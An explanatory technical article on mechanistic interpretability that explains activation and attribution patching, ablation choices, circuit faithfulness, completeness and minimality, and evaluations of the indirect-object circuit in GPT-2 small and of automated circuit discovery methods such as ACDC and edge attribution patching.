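# Attribution patching and faithfulness: when located components explain what a language model does

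## How patching locates components, and what a circuit claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Because training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's billions of weights, researchers have to discover what procedure those weights carry out. Much of this work is localization, which means finding the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling the city where a landmark stands.

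Activation patching locates the parts of a model that affect a behaviour by changing the value of one internal part and measuring how much the output changes. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate this effect without making the change. Researchers group the parts with the largest estimated effects into a "circuit" and offer it as an explanation of the behaviour.

### The transformer as a graph

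The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

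The heads and blocks communicate through a running total at each position, the residual stream. They read from it and add their outputs back to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer $i$ as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the stream, $a$ the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP block. The sum starts from the vector for the token itself. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasize, and the heads within a layer work independently, each adding its own output. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. A head in the ninth layer can therefore read directly what a head in the second layer wrote.

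This structure lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, the parts researchers can intervene on, and an edge joins two components when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched a graph of about 32,000 edges representing GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Researchers can choose the level of detail. They can treat a whole MLP block as one node or give every neuron its own, and can split each node again by token position. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead use learned features, which are directions in the model's activations. They extract these with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, hoping that each feature has a meaning a person can recognize. Finer graphs allow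 more specific explanations, but they grow very quickly. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Activation patching

A component's activation is the value it outputs on a given prompt. Activation patching replaces that value with the one from a different prompt and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

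1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value, and record the output.

The usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference roughly add up. Effects on probability are harder to compare. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels out components that raise both logits equally, such as those that only make a city name likely.

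Suppose that the logit difference is 4 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted prompt, one that gives the model no reason to prefer either answer. With the clean activation of one head in place, the corrupted run yields 3. The normalized effect is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 0.75$$

so that this head alone restores three quarters of the behaviour. The fraction needs some care when the two prompts mirror each other, as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum do. The corrupted run may then start at −4, and a patch that simply damages the model until it has no preference at all brings the difference to 0 and scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason.

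Patching detects different components depending on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with different second prompts. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark. Using an Italian version of the sentence instead identifies those that respond to its language, but may not identify those that recall the city. Components that behave identically on both prompts show no effect, even if the model's output depends on them.

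The procedure above, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In the example, noising the same head might bring the clean run down from 4 to 1, a loss of 0.75, or only to 3.5. Denoising and noising can give different results, for example when other components can supply the same information.

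"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A component late in the network computes its clean activation from clean inputs, so patching in that activation also carries over the results of earlier components. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always recovers the clean answer without locating the components that produced it.

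Patching can also target edges, the connections between components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which sends a component's replaced output only to chosen later components, while the rest still receive the original. This distinguishes a head that affects the model's output directly from one that acts through another head.

### Ablation

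Ablation removes a component's contribution. Since a component always outputs some value, "removing" it means choosing a substitute, and three choices are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which erases whatever varies between prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation replaces the activation with the same component's activation on another prompt. Noising is resample ablation with the corrupted prompt as the source.

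The choice of ablation affects which components appear to contribute. If a head writes exactly the same vector on every prompt, mean and resample ablation leave the model's output unchanged, so the head looks irrelevant, but zero ablation may severely disrupt the output. The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks out the recipient in sentences ending in phrases such as "John gave a drink to", where the subject's name occurs twice in the sentence. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice, which the model uses to solve the task.

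Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from other prompts, and cite an argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from any state it could reach. But Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for their main results, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a model built as a testbed for interpretability, uses zeros.

### The gradient estimate

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, one complete run of the model, for every component and every prompt pair. This is feasible for 144 heads but not for billions of neurons. Attribution patching avoids the need for a separate pass for each component.

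Let $f(a)$ be the value of the metric, say the logit difference, when a component's activation in the current run is $a$ and everything downstream recomputes accordingly. The current activation is $a_{\text{cur}}$ and the activation from the source prompt is $a_{\text{src}}$. Activation patching measures

$$f(a_{\text{src}}) - f(a_{\text{cur}})$$

For a small change in $a$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates $f$ by a straight line with the slope that $f$ has at the current activation:

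$$f(a_{\text{src}}) \approx f(a_{\text{cur}}) + \nabla f(a_{\text{cur}}) \cdot (a_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{cur}})$$

Subtracting $f(a_{\text{cur}})$ from both sides leaves the attribution patching score:

$$\text{score} = \nabla f(a_{\text{cur}}) \cdot (a_{\text{src}} - a_{\text{cur}})$$

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. For example, if a single neuron's activation is 2 in the current run and 6 in the source run, and the logit difference rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The current run is the corrupted one when denoising and the clean one when noising. The estimate is exact if $f$ is a straight line between the two activations, and less accurate the more $f$ curves.

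Attribution patching saves compute by using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give the activations, and each score then takes a multiplication and a sum.

*Attribution Patching*, the post in which Nanda introduced the method, compares its compute with that of activation patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. A 100-token prompt has 120,000 combinations of head and position, and activation patching needs a forward pass for each. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, some 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would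 patch whole heads first and then look at single positions only for the heads that matter.

Linearity also makes scores additive, but only within a layer. The score of a head is the sum of its scores at each position, and the score of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' scores. Adding scores across layers can count the same influence twice, because a head in layer 8 may depend on a head in layer 7.

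Nanda called attribution patching an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique" and suggested checking the highest-scoring activations with activation patching. He argued that missing a component is therefore a worse error than a false alarm, because the check will expose a false alarm but won't be run on a component with a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues take the same approach, ranking components by the size of the gradient score and then working down the list with activation patching.

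### What a circuit claims

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model that is responsible for some behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking what the remaining components can do. A researcher can therefore run a circuit on prompts much as one runs the full model. Proposing a circuit means claiming that its components work together, and a ranked list of components is not enough to establish this.

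Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Wang and colleagues measured it as the gap between the two average logit differences. A normalized version is now common, and Marks and colleagues give it as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average metric when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ the average for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when every component in the graph is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8. Without the baseline $m(\varnothing)$, the empty circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 / 4 instead of 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components lower the metric, and a circuit that leaves them out may outperform the full model.

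A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful alone, yet the model uses both. Completeness is the requirement that the circuit contain everything that contributes, and their test for it is to damage circuit and model in the same way and compare. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, with $F$ for the average logit difference, the quantity

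$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the imagined model, removing all of the first circuit leaves nothing of $C$, while the full model carries on with the second, so the gap is large and the omission comes to light.

Nobody can run this test in full, because a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues searched for damaging subsets by sampling, but many later researchers ablate the whole circuit at once and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts this shortcut on the grounds that the original test is unreliable when too few subsets are sampled. Marks and colleagues measure the surviving behaviour as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, and call this score "completeness", with 0 being best. *Sparse Transformer* reports an 11-neuron circuit with faithfulness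 0.95 and completeness 0.2, which means a little of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated.

The shortcut is a weaker test than the original. Suppose a component outside the circuit takes over when one of the circuit's late components fails, but needs input from the circuit's early components to do so. Ablating the entire circuit also disables this backup, so the circuit scores well even though it omits the backup, which only a partial ablation would reveal.

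Minimality is the opposite demand, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Removing a component and watching for a change is not enough, because a redundant partner may hide its effect. Wang and colleagues therefore ask, for each component $v$, whether there is some set $K$ of other circuit components such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the model with two parallel circuits, every part of the first one passes once the second is gone. Much of the literature makes no claim to minimality, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, and tests only whether the collection is sufficient.

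Sufficiency and necessity therefore also apply to sets of components. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and ablating the whole circuit tests whether it is necessary. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

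### From a score to an explanation

A researcher makes three inferences when they compute gradient scores, keep the top components and present them as the explanation of a behaviour.

Attribution patching uses a gradient score to estimate the effect of patching a single component. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient is the slope at one point, whereas a patch moves the activation some distance, over which the slope can change. Activation patching can measure the actual effect of any given component, but a researcher who checks only the components with high scores will miss those whose scores are too low.

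The components with the largest individual effects need not form a faithful circuit. Each score or single patch describes one change with the rest of the model left alone, while a circuit has to work with nearly everything else ablated at once, and effects can overlap, cancel or depend on each other. Arora and colleagues, like many others, select the highest-scoring components. They then measure the set's faithfulness and completeness by ablation, on prompts they did not use for the selection.

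Even a faithful and complete circuit identifies only places and connections, while a causal account of the behaviour must also explain what each component computes. In Nanda's patching experiment on GPT-2 small, information about a repeated name moves to the end of the sentence around the seventh and eighth layers, but at least two different algorithms would produce this pattern. Conmy and colleagues treat interpreting each component as separate work that begins after the circuit has been found. The evidence for a circuit also comes from one set of prompts and one way of corrupting them, so the predictions of a causal account should be shown to hold for interventions and prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

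## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked out their circuit by hand, for a task that GPT-2 small performs almost perfectly. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The sentences are called ABBA when the indirect object is named first, as in the example above, and BABA when the subject is ("When John and Mary went...").

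Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small assigned the recipient a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure would solve the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this.

### Working back from the output

An attention head computes a query vector at the position where it writes and compares it with a key vector at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value vector the head copies across. One head can therefore influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values, and path patching can test each route separately. The corrupted prompt here is the same sentence with three unrelated names. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver,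 the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the corrupted prompt, holding every other head at its clean output. Record what the receiver would now get as, say, its query.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded query, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

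Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through a third head. MLP blocks are still recomputed, so a "direct" path may run through them. Wang and colleagues started with the final logits as the receiver, found the heads that affect them directly, then made those heads the receivers and repeated the process back to the first layer. They found seven classes of heads. The numbers in the table give the layer and the head within it, counting from zero.

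| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which gives the same information by another route |
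| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, collect this information and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers when these are ablated |

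The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, applied the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also pass this test when the sign is reversed. One speculation is that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

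Path patching into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. Replacing these heads' contributions made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not search the keys in the same way, reasoning that the recipient's name comes early and its key probably holds little task-specific information.

Evidence from outside the task supports the roles proposed for the earlier heads. On sequences of random tokens repeated twice, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three that attend most to a token's earlier copy. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear attention patterns, and 0.10 does not stand out on the random sequences.

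Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, which should have ruined the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and kept eight more heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a selection they call arbitrary. They left every MLP block in place throughout. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit explains how heads move information but not what the MLPs do to it.

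### What the roles add to a list of heads

Because the account says what each class passes on, it makes predictions that a list of 26 locations could not. Wang and colleagues patched the output of the S-inhibition heads from sentences in which they had changed the subject's name, the position of its first occurrence, or both. The logit difference, normally 3.55 on this data, fell to 1.77 when they swapped the name information and to −0.99 when they swapped the position information. Swapping both brought it to −3.16, almost a mirror image of the normal result. A sum of two terms fits all of their variants well:

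$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original information and −1 for inverted information, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is unrelated. The heads therefore rely mainly on where the repeated name stood and less on which name it was, which the three-step procedure does not show.

If GPT-2 small identifies the subject by its repetition, as the account holds, then repeating the recipient as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that anyone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition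 heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which the account does not cover.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With everything outside the circuit except the MLPs mean-ablated, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the behaviour. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurry heads, had a gap of only 0.1. It therefore scores better on faithfulness, even though it omits heads that affect the output.

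Completeness separates the two circuits better, at least at first. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, from both the 26-head circuit and the model left only small gaps between them, whereas the cruder circuit scored well below the model. Wang and colleagues then built sets greedily. At each step they sampled a few heads at random and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. With the resulting sets removed, the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the cruder circuit did about as badly. One of these sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures have no ready interpretation, but a gap that large means the circuit poorly predicts how the model responds to removing some sets of heads.

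Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, which requires some set of other heads whose removal exposes that head's contribution. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, also removing 8.10 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. However, even a very small change was enough to pass. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 passed with a change of about 0.04, roughly 1% of the original behaviour.

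### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that a figure such as 87% means little without something to compare it with, and they devised five statistical tests. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be improbable were that hypothesis true. The symbols $s_C$, $s_M$ and $s_{M \setminus C}$ denote the scores of the circuit, the full model and the model with the circuit ablated.

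- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input: $|P(s_C > s_M) - 0.5| < 0.1$.
- **Independence.** The score that remains after ablating the circuit is statistically independent of the full model's score: $s_{M \setminus C} \perp s_M$.
- **Minimality.** Removing a given edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, with probability above 0.9. For irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.
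- **Sufficiency.** The probability that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit is below 0.9.
- **Partial necessity.** The probability that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one is at most 0.9.

The null hypotheses for equivalence, independence and minimality describe an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes when the test does *not* reject the null. Passing these three tests is weak support because a test can miss a real flaw, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests do so. For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null describes an unremarkable circuit, so a circuit passes when the test rejects the null.

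The tests covered six circuits. Two come from small transformers, each compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. Two others are the indirect-object circuit and a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two are in toy models, one for continuing repeated text (induction) and one for naming the next argument in a Python docstring.

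| Test | Two compiled models | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | conflicting reports |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Partial necessity, against edges from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

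In tests of sufficiency, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, although none of the four that researchers found in trained models meets the ideal.

The indirect-object circuit's failure on the independence test ($p = 0.01$) is more informative than its failure on the equivalence test, because it means that something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. The circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, when equivalence requires about half. But the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that kept exactly 87% of the logit difference on every prompt would never outscore the model.

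When Shi and colleagues tested whether the circuit was minimal, they could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness. This need not contradict the earlier result, since they removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head contributes little. They also replaced activations with those from other prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages. When Shi and colleagues ablated the indirect-object circuit this way, it did more damage than ablating the entire model. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from an ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

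### Prompts on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide individual prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree completely. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and compared the circuit's next-token probabilities with the model's by KL divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical.

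When the corrupted prompt differed from the clean one only in its names, the mean divergence was 0.59 and 99% of pairs stayed below 2.49, but the worst reached 8.83. One of the bad cases is a sentence about Alicia and Steven that ends "Steven gave a kiss to". The full model's top token is "Alicia", but the circuit's is "Steven", by more than five logits. Of the ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this setting, eight involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, though they did not look for these parts, and their data contained only eight objects. All ten cases also share one template ("had a lot of fun at the"), so the wording may matter too.

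Their headline figures are much worse, with a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64, and come from pairing clean prompts with any corrupted prompt, including ones with a different place and object. They defend this pairing by arguing that the claimed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object. That seems fair, but the comparison covers the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues only set out to explain the choice between two names. In many of these cases the circuit's top token is "them", which is neither name. The failure on Alicia and Steven is harder to excuse because the circuit picks the wrong name. The method doesn't produce bad results for every circuit, since the greater-than circuit never exceeded 0.60 with matched prompts.

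Averages also give little information about the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 60,000 indirect-object prompts, 640 of which the model gets wrong, to test whether circuits also explain errors. A circuit that always chose the recipient would agree with the model on almost 99% of these prompts but explain none of the errors.

### Families of prompts

Wang and colleagues pooled ABBA and BABA sentences, which assumes that the model handles both name orders alike. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gave an early reason to doubt this. The circuits of learned features it found closely matched several of the head classes but differed in some details between the two orders.

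Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answers correctly. Their method needs no patching. For each head that matters, it splits the outputs of earlier components along the directions that the head's query and key weights respond to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to a particular token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that wrote them.

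Franco and colleagues compared these circuits by how many edges they share. In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clearly separate clusters, one for each name order (ABBA and BABA), with no visible grouping by template. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they cluster by template instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for four languages group first by name order and then by language.

Many of the signals recur in both of GPT-2 small's clusters. The input to name mover 9.9 changes most. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, so that the two match. In an ABBA prompt, the recipient comes first and so cannot have this feature, and the match depends on vaguer cues about parallel structure.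 If this is right, the key at the recipient's name holds task-specific information, contrary to what Wang and colleagues assumed when they searched only the queries.

The labels are the least reliable part of this analysis, since language models wrote and judged them, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals passed the test for having a meaningful label. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. However, the split into two clusters does not depend on the labels, and it suggests that a circuit built from both orders together can include the right heads without distinguishing two ways the model uses them.

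### The circuit as an answer key

Many researchers who automate circuit discovery test their methods by how well they recover this circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls it the "ground-truth" circuit, but reports that circuit's logit difference as 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 3.62 for the circuit found by the paper's automated method. The automated circuit is therefore more faithful to the model by this measure, even though scoring by overlap counts every head on which the two circuits differ as an error.

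Some of those disagreements will be mistakes by the new method. Others will reflect choices that Wang and colleagues made openly, such as the 2% cutoff for backup heads, the exclusion of MLPs and the pooling of name orders. Still others will reflect the fifth of the edges that Shi and colleagues found unnecessary. An overlap score does not distinguish the new method's mistakes from the other disagreements. Even Franco and colleagues validate their tracing partly by its overlap with published circuits, including this one, before showing that the indirect-object prompts divide into two families.

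Later papers can also misreport the circuit. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) uses it as ground truth for explanations of 50 prompts but labels head 10.0 a backup name mover, whereas Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three regular name movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, gave its main classes of heads and what they do, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI agent built on such a model may therefore appear to rediscover the circuit when it is only repeating its training data.

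## Edge attribution patching on circuits already found by hand

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand, choosing at each stage which heads to follow further back. Conmy and colleagues automated this search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which measures every effect by patching. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those measurements with gradient estimates. Researchers first judged both methods by how well they recovered circuits already found by hand.

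### Pruning one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the model's whole graph and works from the output back to the input:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the output.
2. For one of the edges into that node, substitute the edge's activation from the corrupted prompt and run the model.
3. If the predictions barely change, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

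"Barely" means less than a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher chooses. With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for what remains of the graph and $e$ for the edge under test, ACDC removes $e$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. All the edges removed so far stay corrupted during each test. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove the first without loss but will then keep the second, because by that point the behaviour depends on it. The drawback is that the result can depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where it did. The search also needs a forward pass for every edge, about 32,000 for GPT-2 small, and a new search for every threshold.

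On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run selected only heads from the published circuit. But ACDC tends to miss the negative name movers. With logit difference as the metric, it never recovered them, because these heads lower the logit difference and removing them looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

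To compare methods across all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues treated the published circuit as the correct answer. Loosening the threshold makes a method include more edges, both from the circuit and from outside it. Plotting the proportion of circuit edges included against the proportion of other edges included gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 if every circuit edge enters before any other edge, and about 0.5 if the order is random. ACDC with KL divergence scored 0.98 on the docstring task, 0.87 on indirect objects and 0.85 on greater-than. When it used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference, it scored 0.97 on docstrings, 0.59 on indirect objects and 0.46 on greater-than.

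One baseline in the same experiments is in effect attribution patching on components, but with absolute values. With the task metrics, it scored 0.82 on docstrings, 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.71 on greater-than, so a gradient method already outscored ACDC on two of the three tasks.

### Scoring every edge from gradients

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient estimate to edges. A node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote, so changing what node $v$ reads from node $u$ changes $v$'s input by the same amount. The score of the edge is therefore

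$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of a loss $L$ (for example, the negative logit difference) with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the clean prompt. Scoring every edge in the model again takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

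The scores become a circuit in four steps:

1. Average each edge's score over many prompt pairs.
2. Rank the edges by absolute value, so that edges with a strong negative effect also rank high.
3. Keep the top $k$ edges.
4. Remove every node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left, along with its remaining edges, and repeat until there are no such nodes.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* describes the last step. A node with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input, so it contributes no more than it would outside the circuit.

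EAP cannot use KL divergence as its loss. On the clean run, the divergence would compare the unpatched model's predictions with themselves, so it would be at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used the task metrics.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks, using the hand-found circuits as the ground truth. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the published circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. They also claim that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. This overstates the difference between the methods, because the published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once and the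 number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In a large model, ACDC still needs far more than the three passes EAP uses.

On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues also combined the two methods, using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The resulting circuit matched the published one more closely than the circuit from EAP alone. Syed and colleagues recommend this order for future searches.

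### How poor scores can recover a known circuit

EAP estimates the effects that patching measures, but its success may not come from the accuracy of those estimates. Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on the docstring model, which is small enough for them to patch every edge. The gradient scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), so a straight-line fit accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

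Their fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about 0.52 even if the estimated and measured effects had the same spread. Their better evidence comes from the most extreme individual edges, where they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full change. Gradient scores can also underestimate effects, as the next section shows for attention heads.

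An ROC curve is unaffected by most of these errors because it depends only on the order of the edges. Suppose a circuit has three edges with measured effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and three edges outside it have effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. If the gradient scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0 for the circuit's edges and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the others, they rank the circuit's weakest edge first and understate its strongest by a factor of four, and $R^2$ is below 0.01. But every circuit edge still ranks above every other edge, so the area under the curve is 1.

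Ranking edges by absolute value also hides sign errors. The researchers who identified the published circuit used attention patterns and their own judgement as well as patching, so the circuit is not simply a list of the edges with the largest individual effects. A method's results can therefore differ from the patching measurements and still agree with the published circuit.

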